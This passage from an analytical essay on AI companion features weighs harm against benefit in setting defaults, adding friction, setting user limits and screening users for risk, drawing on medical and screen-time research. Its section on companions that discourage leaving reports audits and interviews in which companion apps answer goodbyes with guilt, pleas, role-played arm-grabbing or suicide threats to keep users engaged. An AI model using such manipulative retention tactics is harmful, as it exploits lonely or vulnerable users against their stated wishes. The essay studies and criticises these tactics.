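Here τ is the share of patients the treatment saves minus the share it kills, *h* is the share it kills, *g* is the value of saving a patient and *l* is the loss from killing one. If *g* and *l* are equal, any positive τ is enough. If *l* is twice *g*, τ must be at least as large as *h*.

An example from Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, shows the two rules disagreeing. The current antidote to a deadly snakebite fails in the one-sixth of people who have a certain genetic condition. A new antidote fails in the one-seventh who have a different, unrelated condition. Doctors can't test for either and can give only one antidote. Among 42 typical patients:

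| Type of patient | Number |
|---|---|
| Survives with either antidote | 30 |
| Survives only with the new one | 6 |
| Survives only with the current one | 5 |
| Dies with either | 1 |

Switching to the new antidote reduces deaths from seven to six, so under a rule based on average outcomes, doctors should switch. If killing someone counts twice as much as failing to save someone, the five deaths that switching causes outweigh the six it prevents, and doctors should keep the current antidote. The result of this second rule depends on which antidote came first. If doctors had started with the new one, going back would save five people and kill six, so they should keep the new one.

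Critics find this unacceptable. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn call the general approach "dangerously misguided" in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023). *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* adds that patients normally can't find out which type they were, so nobody can check directly whether such a policy achieved its aim.

Comparing more than two options in pairs can also produce a circular ranking. In *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), Amit Sawant and Mats Stensrud compare three invented policies for tuberculosis, choosing in each pair the one that leaves more patients better off than worse off. By this rule, strong antibiotics do at least as well as no treatment, and weak antibiotics do at least as well as strong ones. But at least two-thirds of patients do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. The rule ignores how much better or worse each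 patient does, and on a simple six-point scale all three policies have the same average. A company could get the same circular result if it compared on, off and active choice in pairs and counted only how many users did better.

Benedikt Koch, Kosuke Imai and Tomasz Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that unequal weights can be consistent if the decision-maker ranks what happened together with what would have happened otherwise. They apply the snakebite numbers to a judge choosing between release and cash bail. In their example, bail prevents the rearrest of about 14% of defendants but causes the rearrest of about 12%. A judge might reasonably refuse to impose it because the state would be causing the second group's rearrests. Their proof shows that such a preference can be coherent, but not that a company should have it.

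In weighing the harms of companion mode, it matters why some users are harmed. Gelman and Mikhaeil think giving harm extra weight makes no sense in Russian roulette, where chance decides who dies and reducing the risk is better for every player. They find the extra weight easier to defend when stable traits determine whom a change helps and whom it hurts. Nobody yet knows whether harm from companions depends more on such traits or on circumstances, such as a bereavement soon after someone starts using one.

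It is also unclear what counts as acting, since the company chooses the default either way. Harm could count double when the company turned the feature on and once when the user did. If half of the harmed users opt in, having the feature on by default then gives −250 and having it off by default gives 195, so off by default is best. But the company also designed the persona that persuaded those users to opt in, and a user who didn't know the risk is only partly responsible.

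### Users with few alternatives

Withdrawal looks safe in these totals partly because each person who benefits gains only 1 unit. Suppose 50 of the 950 are housebound, or have disabilities that make it hard to meet people, and each gains 10 units because a companion is the best company available to them. With harm counted double, starting with the feature on now gives 1,400 − 1,200 = 200. If all 50 opt in, along with 60% of the other 900, starting with it off gives 1,040 − 750 = 290, even if half of the harmed users opt in. Both defaults are better than withdrawal.

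Gains of this size would also change the answer under the other positions. A gain of 10 is much more plausibly relevant to a loss of 15, and the priority view would give it extra weight if these users started out badly off. Someone who has thought about their options and wants a companion has a strong complaint if the company removes it to protect other people.

But the 50 large gains are an assumption. None of the trials described earlier measured benefits like these, and the 2025 survey of Character.AI users found no sign that companions helped people with few friends the most. Companion mode may also harm some isolated or disabled people. A company would need to study these users directly before using their interests to justify a default for everyone.

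### The company's own interest

The company also has a financial interest in the answer. In the example where half of the harmed users opt in, 990 people keep companion mode if it starts on, 595 if it starts off and none if the company withdraws it. If revenue rises with use, the company earns most by starting it on, whatever the effect on welfare. It therefore has a reason to prefer a low weight on harm, or to appeal to users' freedom when the welfare totals look bad.

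The company's usual measurements could hide the harm. As Kallus notes, online platforms often judge a change by engagement or retention. A user who talks to the companion every night because they have stopped seeing friends would raise both. If, before a trial began, the company published how much weight it would give to harm, it at least could not choose a weight afterwards to suit the result.

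## How hard should it be to switch the feature on, and off again?

With companion mode off by default and half of the harmed users opting in, the total was 195 units. The company might raise that total by making the feature harder to turn on, so that fewer of those 25 harmed users opt in. But this friction also stops people the feature would help, and who it stops depends on the kind of friction.

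### Four kinds of friction

A toggle buried three menus deep stops people who are only mildly interested or who dislike settings pages, but lets through anyone who badly wants the feature. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) point out in *Digital addiction* that most phones and large platforms already have tools for limiting screen time, but people rarely use them, partly because they sit deep in settings menus. When they guided people through setting limits in an experiment, 89% used the limits. A buried toggle for companion mode would probably also keep out many people who would have been glad of it.

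A waiting period tests whether a user still wants the feature later. If companion mode started a day after the request, someone who asked for it at two in the morning after a breakup could reconsider after some sleep, and someone who still wanted it would lose only a day. But a lonely person may want a companion just as much the next evening, and companion mode can still harm someone who keeps wanting it.

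The company could briefly explain how the companion's memory works and how heavy use might affect friendships, then ask questions to test whether the user has understood. This would help people who had misunderstood the feature, but it would do little for those who already understand it and don't know that they are among the 50.

A limit set in advance holds users to an earlier decision. A user might decide at lunchtime that the companion will stop at 11 p.m., and the app would then make this hard to change at 10:59. Gambling sites offer similar tools. A deposit limit caps the money a gambler can pay in, and under self-exclusion the gambler asks the operator to refuse their bets for a fixed period. Unlike a hurdle to switching the feature on, a nightly limit leaves it available for the rest of the day, so it can reduce use without removing the whole benefit.

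### When a hurdle is worth its cost

In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, the economists Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) argue that deliberate inconvenience, which they call an "ordeal", can help direct a benefit to the people who gain most from it. In their example, one person would gain 100 units of welfare from a government payment and another would gain only 10. If applying takes 11 units' worth of trouble, only the first person applies, so the government doesn't have to find out who needs the payment more.

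An ordeal is better at selecting the people who most need a benefit if it burdens them less than it burdens others. Nichols and Zeckhauser consider a rule that insurance pays for treatment only in hospital. Very ill people mostly prefer to be in hospital anyway, so the rule burdens them little and deters people who are less ill. But such a rule can also burden seriously ill people, such as a girl with viral encephalitis who wanted to be at home. Medicaid, the American public insurance programme, would cover her only in hospital, which was more expensive, until President Reagan had the requirement waived for her.

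For companion mode, the hurdle has to deter harmed users more than users who benefit. Suppose it cuts opt-in from 60% to 50% among the 950 users who benefit. Then 95 fewer of them opt in, which loses 95 units of benefit. Each harmed user it keeps out prevents 15 units of harm, so it must keep out just over six of them to break even. Opt-in among the 50 harmed users must therefore fall by at least 13 percentage points, from 50% to 37% or lower.

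| Hurdle | Opt-in among the others | Opt-in among the harmed | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 195 |
| Stops only the others | 50% | 50% | 100 |
| Stops both by 10 points | 50% | 40% | 175 |
| Stops slightly more of the harmed | 50% | 36% | 205 |
| Stops most of the harmed | 50% | 20% | 325 |

These totals leave out the nuisance of the hurdle. If it takes 0.1 units of benefit from each of the roughly 490 people who get past it, the hurdle must keep out ten harmed users instead of seven to be worthwhile. Counting harm double makes the hurdle easier to justify, because use among harmed users then has to fall by only just over 6 points. But at that weight, a hurdle that cut use by 10 points in both groups would only raise the total from −180 to −125, and withdrawing the feature would still be better.

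The hurdle could fail completely if harmed users strongly crave the feature. A hurdle sorts people by how much they expect to gain. Nichols and Zeckhauser's applicants judge this correctly, but harmed companion users may not. Suppose each of the 50 harmed users felt 2 units better off, as in the earlier example, and each of the others felt the 1 unit they really gain. A hurdle that took 1.5 units of effort would then turn away everyone the feature helps and nobody it harms.

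The real pattern is unlikely to be so extreme, but the danger is greatest for people who return after giving the feature up. Some participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues wanted the model more while liking it less, and someone in that state might go to great trouble to switch the feature back on for very little enjoyment. Making the feature harder to switch on therefore does not necessarily make it safer. Each increase in difficulty may put off more of the casual, contented users, so that people at risk make up a larger share of those who remain.

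The company could test a hurdle without knowing who the 50 are. It would randomly assign new users to a version with or without the hurdle, then compare the well-being of everyone in the two groups, including those who never turned companion mode on. Comparing only the people who opted in would be misleading, because the hurdle affects who opts in. Like other trials of slow harm, the test might have to run for a year or more.

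### Limits people set for themselves

The best evidence on advance limits comes from research on phone use. In 2020, Allcott and colleagues used Facebook advertisements to recruit about 2,000 American adults, who all installed an Android app that recorded their screen time. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set daily limits on their other apps. Once someone reached a limit, the app blocked further use, and any change to a limit took effect only the next day.

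Over 12 weeks, people with access to the limits used social media for 22 minutes a day less than the control group, or about 16% less. The effect remained stable, so it was probably not just novelty. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. Someone willing to pay to restrict themselves presumably expects to have trouble keeping to their plans otherwise.

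The limits reduced social media use but raised a measure of subjective well-being by only 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. People did report fewer signs of addiction, such as using their phones longer than intended. A company that gave companion users a similar tool could not assume that less use would improve their well-being, so it would have to measure both.

The need for limits also varied widely. Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to the experiment and estimate that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of social media a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A single limit for everyone would burden the first group for the sake of the second, so the researchers favour tools that let people choose how much help they get. But people must first recognise that they have a problem, and participants consistently underestimated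 how much they would use social media in future.

A limit also has to be strict enough to work without being so strict that people abandon it. In the phone experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to limits they could extend at once, after a wait of two, five or 20 minutes, or not at all. The researchers tried delays because temptation may fade quickly, so someone deciding whether to use more Instagram in 20 minutes may choose more sensibly than someone deciding whether to use it now. Allcott and colleagues are still studying how these versions compare, and they call the right amount of friction an open question.

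A badly chosen time limit can increase use. Techno Sapiens' *Are screen time limits backfiring* describes experiments in which people who set themselves a limit tended to spend more time on an activity, unless the limit was very low. In the last experiment, the researchers randomly assigned some people to choose a limit of 10 to 40 seconds for a short task, and these people spent less time on it than people with no limit. Perhaps a generous limit feels like an allowance to use up. In the phone experiment, by contrast, the researchers helped people set limits to match their ideal use, which for about 40% was more than a fifth below their actual use.

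Stricter commitments carry a different risk. John, in *When Commitment Fails*, argues that a commitment can harm people who pick the wrong one, and presents evidence that people often do. Someone who overestimates their willpower might agree to a penalty too weak to change their behavior, and then have to pay it as well. With companion mode, a lonely user might lock themselves out for six months and regret it within a week.

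The people in the phone experiment knew their habits well, but new users of AI companions have no past use to compare with their ideal. A company might therefore do better to help users set a limit after a few weeks than on the first day.

### TikTok's 60-minute default

In March 2023, TikTok introduced a default daily limit of 60 minutes for users under 18, which they could easily bypass or turn off. Much of what the public knows about the limit's effect comes from a poorly redacted complaint that Kentucky's attorney general filed in a 2024 lawsuit against TikTok. Kentucky Public Radio recovered the hidden passages by copying and pasting them, according to *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024). A judge then sealed the complaint.

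According to the complaint, TikTok's experiment found that the limit reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a fall of about 1.4%. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports the state's allegation that TikTok did not count less screen time as a measure of success, and that the first measure it did use was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". The complaint also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%.

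These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit. TikTok's spokesman said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context, and defended the default limit as a voluntary safety feature. But if the 10% threshold was real, a limit as effective as the one in the phone experiment would have been redesigned because it was too effective.

The two limits are not directly comparable, because one applied to teenagers on a single app and the other to adult volunteers on several. Still, the contrast suggests why a default can have so much effect in pension plans but had so little here. An employee can ignore a pension default for years without wanting to change it, whereas a teenager reaches the 60-minute limit just when they want another video, and can dismiss it almost without effort. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive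 design in breach* (2026) similarly describes TikTok's time-management tools as easy to dismiss and as adding little friction. A one-hour default on companion mode would probably fail in the same way if users could remove it with a single tap.

### Companions that discourage leaving

Friction can also hinder people who want to stop, and with companions some of it comes from the conversation itself. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) said goodbye 200 times on each of six popular companion apps and classified the replies. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion before each farewell.

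On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59.0% on PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31.0%. The most common type implied that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellness and produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently work without them. The audit can't show whether the other companies intended these replies, and users create many of the characters on some of the apps.

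The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people talking. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave at any time. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the farewell | Average further time (seconds) | Average further messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
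|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something more to tell | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint about leaving so early | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea that the companion needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral goodbye, but the researchers found no sign that people stayed because they were enjoying themselves. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five replies. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that about three-quarters of the people had said again that they wanted to leave, and that many were just being polite.

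The hint is the most troubling of the five for a company that relies on complaints to find problems, because it held people longest without measurably increasing their intention to quit. A company that watched only cancellations and angry reviews would notice the grabbed arm but miss the hint.

An extra minute and a half at the end of one chat is not serious harm, and the participants had met the companion only that day. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* examines longer relationships, using interviews with 16 young adults from seven countries who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen of the young adults also shared parts of their chats.

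One woman decided to delete her companion after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. A man who tried to leave the app Kindroid went back because the companions seemed so lifelike. Another woman's AI boyfriend would block her after arguments, and trying to win him back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more. One companion, a character another user had created from a book, threatened suicide, which left the woman talking to it afraid to try another AI relationship. The sample is small and includes people who had posted publicly about their companions, so it shows that these things happen but not how often.

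Leaving would still hurt some users if the pleas were removed. As Knox and colleagues note, companions have no natural point at which the relationship ends, and some Replika users describe guilt and shame at deleting a companion or leaving it idle. Knox and colleagues also mention a gentler ending from the 1990s, in which some Tamagotchis, the pocket-sized digital pets, grew up, found a partner and left without dying. A similar story might help users who would otherwise feel they were abandoning someone.

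### Should leaving always be easier than starting?

One reason to make companion mode easier to turn off than on is that users who want to leave have tried it, while new users are guessing how it will affect them. Another is that keeping a harmed user from leaving does much more harm than letting someone else leave by mistake. For each harmed user it keeps from leaving, an obstacle must prevent at least 15 mistaken exits among other users, or it does more harm than good.

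Switching the feature off should never take more steps or more time than switching it on. The company has a financial interest in keeping users, so it may be tempted to call any obstacle to leaving a protection against hasty decisions. Outsiders can easily compare the steps and time each takes, without having to prove what the company intended.

However, people do leave on impulse. A user who deletes a companion after a quarrel could lose two years of shared memories in a few seconds. The calculation also changes for housebound users who gain 10 units each, because preventing two mistaken exits among them would outweigh trapping one harmed user. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* recommends that companions accept the end of a relationship gracefully, but that alone doesn't restore deleted memories.

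Most of this conflict disappears if switching off and deleting are separate actions. Companion mode could stop at once, while the company kept the memories for 30 days in case the user changed their mind. A plain confirmation before deletion seems harmless. Everyone in the farewell experiment who pressed the button to end the conversation had to confirm it, and those who had received a neutral goodbye still left after an average of 16 seconds. The confirmation should come from the app rather than the affectionate persona. When the woman who doubted her decision to delete her companion logged in again several years later for the study, it told her that it had missed her, so the company should delete the memories automatically after 30 days.

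Self-imposed limits need different treatment. A user who has asked the companion to stop at 11 p.m. may want that setting to be hard to change at midnight. The principle of easy exit requires that stopping or using the feature less stay easy. A delay in lifting the limit doesn't violate it, because lifting the limit means using the feature more.

The hardest question is how easily users should be able to switch companion mode back on. If they have to wait another week, a user who is unsure may never risk switching it off, even to see how a month without it feels. If they can return instantly, someone who left because companion mode was isolating them can be back the same evening. The company could let users choose, as they switch it off, whether to allow themselves to return at any time or to make themselves wait. By then they would have some experience of the feature and would already have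 managed to stop.

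## Can the system tell beforehand who will be harmed?

If the company could recognise the 50 harmed users in advance, it could leave companion mode off for them and on for the other 950. Doctors have tried to predict who will be harmed by drugs that help most patients and injure a few. The predictions worked very well for the HIV drug abacavir and much less well for antidepressants.

### A gene test for a drug reaction

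Abacavir can cause an allergic reaction in the first six weeks of treatment, with symptoms such as fever and rash. The symptoms fade quickly once the patient stops taking the drug, but taking it again can be life-threatening. In 2002, two research groups independently linked the reaction to a gene variant called HLA-B\*5701.

In *HLA-B\*5701 Screening for Hypersensitivity to Abacavir*, Mallal, Phillips and colleagues (2008) report PREDICT-1, a trial of screening for the variant. They randomly assigned 1,956 patients in 19 countries to two groups. They tested one group before treatment and kept carriers off abacavir, and gave the other group the drug without prior screening. About 5.6% of all the patients carried the variant.

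Doctors often mistake other illnesses for this reaction. In earlier blinded trials, they had reported it in 2% to 7% of patients who were not taking abacavir. The PREDICT-1 researchers therefore tested each suspected case some weeks later with a skin patch containing the drug. They confirmed reactions in 23 of 842 unscreened patients (2.7%) and in none of 802 screened patients. Doctors had diagnosed reactions, including the mistaken ones, in 7.8% of unscreened patients and 3.4% of screened patients.

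In the unscreened group, 23 of the 48 carriers had a confirmed reaction, compared with none of the 794 other patients. The test therefore missed no confirmed reactions, but about half of the patients it flagged did not have one. Mallal and colleagues estimate that screening 100 patients prevents about four diagnosed reactions and denies the drug to two people who would have tolerated it.

The gene test works so well because the variant is part of the cause. As *Parsing interindividual drug variability* explains, abacavir binds specifically to the protein that the variant produces. The test's measured accuracy also depended on using a patch test to confirm reactions. Measured against doctors' diagnoses alone, the gene test would have appeared to catch only 45.5% of reactions, because many of those diagnoses were probably wrong. A company has no comparable way to confirm harm from an AI companion,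 so even a good predictor could look poor when measured against a vague survey of well-being.

A predictor also needs checking in each population where it will be used. *Pharmacogenomics of antibacterial and antiviral therapies* describes a study in which the variant identified at most 16% of reactions in Black patients, although the study included only 78 of them. Mallal and colleagues blame mistaken diagnoses for such results, and cite another study in which every confirmed case, among both Black and white patients, had the variant.

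### Antidepressants and age

For antidepressants, the best-known predictor of harm is much cruder. *Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults* (Stone, Laughren and colleagues, 2009) pooled 372 placebo-controlled trials with 99,231 participants for the FDA. The table covers the 77,207 participants who had psychiatric disorders. An odds ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common on the drug than on placebo.

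| Age | Suicidal thoughts or behaviour, odds ratio (95% interval) | Suicidal behaviour only, odds ratio (95% interval) | Extra cases of thoughts or behaviour per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 1.62 (0.97–2.71) | 2.30 (1.04–5.09) | +5.3 |
| 25–64 | 0.79 (0.64–0.98) | 1.03 (0.68–1.58) | −1.5 |
| 65 and over | 0.37 (0.18–0.76) | 0.06 (0.01–0.58) | −6.3 |

(The paper's abstract gives 0.87 for suicidal behaviour at ages 25 to 64, but in the full results that is the figure for everyone aged 25 or over.)

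Across all ages, the odds ratio for suicidal thoughts or behaviour was 0.83, an average that hid the problem among young adults. But age is a poor predictor of which patients will be harmed. About 1.3% of under-25s on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 0.8% on placebo, so doctors who withheld the drugs from everyone under 25 would prevent one case for roughly every 187 patients they left untreated. With abacavir, they prevent one confirmed reaction for about every two carriers they exclude.

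Age probably stands in for a cause that Stone and colleagues could not identify. In their model, the odds ratio falls by 2.6% with each year of age, so the estimates for patients of 24 and 26 differ little. They suggest that the drugs may promote suicidal thoughts in some patients and relieve them in others. If so, the extra 5.3 cases per 1,000 would be the number harmed minus the number helped. Only eight people in all the trials died by suicide, too few to show whether the drugs affect deaths.

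### A warning with disputed side effects

In 2005, the FDA added a prominent boxed warning to antidepressants about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents, and in 2007 it extended the warning to young adults. It wanted doctors to monitor these patients more closely. According to The Hospitalist, a review by Soumerai and colleagues (2024), *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, found that visits to doctors for depression then fell by 20% to 40% and antidepressant use by 20% to 50%, while suicides and poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose abruptly. Soumerai and colleagues want the FDA to replace the boxed warning with a routine one.

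Spielmans and colleagues (2020) had already argued in *Duty to Warn* that the evidence justified the warning and that the warning had not caused the claimed rise in suicidality. In a commentary with the same title, Goodman and Storch (2020) point out that the evidence on the warning's effects is mostly correlational. Nobody randomised who received the warning, so other changes over the same years could explain the trends. Goodman chaired the FDA committee whose hearings led to the warning.

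The disagreement continues. *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* (Dawson and Pies, 2026) concludes that the drugs seem protective overall in adults and do not increase completed suicide in younger people. This does not rule out more suicidal thoughts or attempts among the young. The same month, the British medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced a new boxed warning in patient leaflets and said its aim was "not to discourage use".

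Similarly, if a company warned all young users about companion mode, some users the mode would have helped might stay away, and the company would struggle to tell whether the warning had done more good than harm.

### Personalised defaults

A default can depend on what the company knows about each user. Sunstein has argued for these personalised defaults where people's needs differ, because they can give people something close to what they would have chosen without having to ask everyone. An online shop that remembers a customer's address does this well, since past choices are a good guide to what the customer wants.

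Past choices are a worse guide for companion mode, because some users may enjoy a companion that harms them. The company has to predict how the companion will change a user's well-being, which is easy to confuse with predicting how well off the user will be. Someone who is depressed today will probably have lower well-being than average in six months whether or not they use a companion. A signal can therefore predict low well-being accurately without predicting whom the feature will harm.

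**Age** is the signal companies already use, as with ChatGPT's age prediction. There are few published error rates for the systems large AI companies use, but research on a related task gives some idea of the difficulty. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether a 13- to 17-year-old had written a Reddit post. In a test on 1,000 posts, the model found 74.0% of the posts by teenagers, and 95.4% of its teenage labels were correct.

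The reported figures imply that about 31% of the test posts were by teenagers and that the model wrongly flagged 1.6% of the rest as teenage. If only 5% of a service's users were teenagers, 71% of its flags would be correct at the same error rates, instead of 95%. The researchers did not verify the writers' ages, so the model's accuracy at predicting real ages could differ. A company might do better with months of account activity than with a single post. But even perfect age prediction would show only a user's age. The companion trials described earlier enrolled adults, so they can't show how much more often teenagers are harmed.

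Users' stated purpose is easy to collect but unreliable. A question at sign-up would miss many companionship users, since few people in the 2025 survey of Character.AI users named companionship as their main purpose. Isolation was associated with low well-being in that survey whether or not people used chatbots for companionship, so screening for it may identify lonely people without identifying those whom a companion would make lonelier.

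**Hours of use** can help predict harm when someone has used a general assistant for months before switching on companion mode. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Frequency of use correlated at 0.53 with how strongly they agreed that they were dependent on AI. That is fairly strong for a single question, but it may be partly circular, because participants counted constant use as a sign of dependence. Much of the dependence they described involved handing tasks to the chatbot rather than relying on it emotionally.

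Existing questionnaires did badly at identifying dependent users, though they might seem more precise than usage logs. When Milton and colleagues gave participants established scales, the 74 who called themselves dependent did not score as dependent.

### Looking for overreliance in conversations

**Conversation content** is the most informative signal and the most intrusive. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. The researchers looked for 14 behaviours that might indicate emotional overreliance, such as letting the AI decide whether one's feelings are justified or claiming that only the AI can meet one's needs. They recorded harm separately, and only when the conversation linked the harm to the AI.

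At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but harm appeared in only 10.5%. A company that treated each of these behaviours as a danger sign would flag most companion users. The most common behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, which is roughly the intended use of a companion app. The behaviours were also unevenly spread, with five conversations containing 60.7% of the messages that showed them.

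The researchers then asked three openly available language models to find the behaviours. At least one set-up worked satisfactorily for 12 of the 14. The models found no examples of the other two, which were users saying they no longer need to talk to other people (five examples in the data) and users returning compulsively to the AI (one example). These were the rarest behaviours, but they may be among the most important for detecting a user's gradual isolation.

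The good results also came from test sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour, which is far more than in real conversations. For example, only about 0.7% of users' messages showed them letting the AI judge their emotions. The best detector for this behaviour scored 0.93 on a measure that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found. If both shares were 0.93 in the test, then with the same error rates, only about 27% of alarms in ordinary conversations would be correct. The true figure might be higher, because the researchers deliberately used similar behaviours for half of the negative examples.

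Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether these behaviours predict later harm, which they note would require longer studies. The behaviours appeared in conversations with companions, so someone who has only asked an assistant for recipes may show none of them before turning on companion mode. Monitoring after that point can provide better evidence, but by then the user has been exposed.

### What a fairly good test would achieve

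Suppose the company had a test that caught 80% of the users who would be harmed and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. Among 1,000 users, it would flag 40 of the 50 who would be harmed and 95 of the 950 who would benefit. If the company kept the flagged users out of companion mode, 855 people would gain 1 unit each and 10 would lose 15 each. The net gain would be 855 − 150 = 705 units, compared with 200 if everyone used companion mode.

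Most of the flags would be wrong, since only 40 of the 135 flagged users would be at risk. The test is still worth using because each correct flag prevents a loss of 15 units and each wrong one causes a loss of only 1.

A personalised default would be less restrictive than a ban, because flagged users could still switch the feature on. The next table uses the earlier assumptions that 20% of harmed users leave if the feature starts on, and that 60% of the users it helps opt in if it starts off.

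| Policy | Total if half of harmed users opt in | Total if 10% of harmed users opt in |
|---|---|---|
| On for everyone | 350 | 350 |
| Off for everyone | 195 | 495 |
| Off for flagged users, on for the rest | 492 | 732 |
| Flagged users kept out, on for the rest | 735 | 735 |

The personalised default beats both uniform defaults in each case. When few harmed users opt in, the personalised default does almost as well as the ban and still lets users decide. The ban does much better only when many flagged users override a default that was protecting them.

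The company could never check the 80% directly, but it could randomly switch companion mode on or off for flagged users and compare the two groups' average welfare. In this example, the feature would change flagged users' welfare by an average of −3.7 units and everyone else's by +0.8. If the average change among flagged users were positive, the company would have no good reason to exclude the whole group, at least if it counted harm and benefit equally. It could also test the whole policy by copying PREDICT-1 and randomly assigning new users to a screened or an unscreened version of the service.

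### When harm is rare

The same test does much worse if only one user in 1,000 is at risk. Among 100,000 users, it would catch 80 of the 100 at risk and wrongly flag 9,990 others, or about 125 for each person caught. Keeping flagged users out would be worthwhile only if the harm to each person at risk were at least 125 times the benefit to each person wrongly flagged.

In general, the number of people wrongly flagged for each one caught is:

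((1 − p) × f) / (p × s)

Here *p* is the share of users at risk, *s* is the share of them the test catches, and *f* is the share of other users it wrongly flags. The result is also how many times larger the harm must be than the benefit. In the table, *s* is always 80%.

| Share of users at risk | Wrongly flagged per person caught, if *f* is 10% | If *f* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 12 | 1.2 |
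| 0.15% | 83 | 8.3 |
| 0.1% | 125 | 12 |
| 0.07% | 178 | 18 |

When harm is rare, reducing false alarms matters much more than catching a few more cases. Catching 100% of cases instead of 80% would lower the number of false alarms per case caught only from 125 to 100, while cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would lower it to about 12.

The lowest rates in the table are realistic for a general assistant. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It gave the same figure for signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of weekly users, so even 0.07% is hundreds of thousands of people.

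These rates don't measure harm caused by a chatbot, because many people in a suicidal crisis would have been in one anyway, and some may be getting useful support. The chatbot could harm a much smaller share of users than 0.15% in any one week, although weekly rates also miss people whose crisis comes later.

The share of users at risk may be far higher in companion apps. Nguyen and colleagues' study found harm in 10.5% of conversations. If 10.5% of users were also at risk, the same test would wrongly flag only about one person for each one it caught. But people who donate conversations may be unusual, and some of the harm was mild or brief. For example, one man was upset when he told Replika that his wife had cheated on him and it asked his name. People who use an ordinary assistant for comfort fall between these two groups. Nguyen and colleagues cite American surveys in which 4% of adults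 used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice.

A company therefore can't assume that a test that works in a companion app will work in a general assistant. For the most serious harms, a ratio of 125 might still be acceptable, since preventing one death matters far more than making 125 people's evenings slightly better. That argument holds only if excluding flagged users prevents deaths, and it fails if the companion was keeping some of them alive.

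### Objections to screening

Screening conversations means inspecting some of the most private things people write. Nguyen and colleagues warn that safety monitoring could become surveillance, especially if a company kept the results as a lasting profile or used them to increase engagement. Companies would be tempted to do this because a score for emotional dependence may also identify the customers least likely to leave.

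Recording a judgement that someone is vulnerable is different from storing what they wrote, which a company offering long memory already does. The company could reduce the intrusion by asking permission, using the score only to set the default, and then deleting it. Nguyen and colleagues ran their models locally, so they sent none of the donated chats to an outside AI provider. Even so, scanning everyone's chats is much easier to justify in an app where one user in 20 is at risk than in an assistant where one in 1,000 is.

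Screening can also stigmatise people by treating an unusual relationship as an illness. A user who finds companion mode switched off might conclude that the company thinks they are unstable. The company could soften this by giving a specific reason for the default, such as recent late-night use, and showing how to change it. It should not hide the reason, because users can't correct a mistake they don't know about. Someone has to decide what counts as too much reliance, and Nguyen and colleagues think users should have a say in when a system intervenes.

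The most serious objection is that screening may exclude the lonely people who have most to gain. Suppose again that 50 of the 950 are housebound or isolated and gain 10 units each. If the test wrongly flags 10% of them and 10% of the other 900, the lost benefit is 140 units. If it flags all 50 and 45 of the others, the overall error rate is the same but the loss is 545 units. Catching the 40 harmed users saves 600 units, so the net benefit of screening falls from 460 units to 55.

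A test that relies on isolation or distress is likely to flag some users whom the feature helps. One woman in Nguyen and colleagues' study told her AI companion that it had helped keep her alive and that she felt guilty for not spending more time with it. A detector might flag her because of the guilt. The best way to address this problem is to give flagged users a default they can change. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should not justify a high-stakes response.

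Finally, people can hide their state, which patients could not do with the abacavir gene. A teenager can claim to be 25, and a lonely adult who knows that admitting loneliness will disable companion mode can claim to have plenty of friends. If half of the 40 harmed users whom the test would have caught hid their state, the total would fall from 705 units to 405. That is still better than the 200 units without screening, provided the test costs little and the users who hide are harmed no more severely than the rest.

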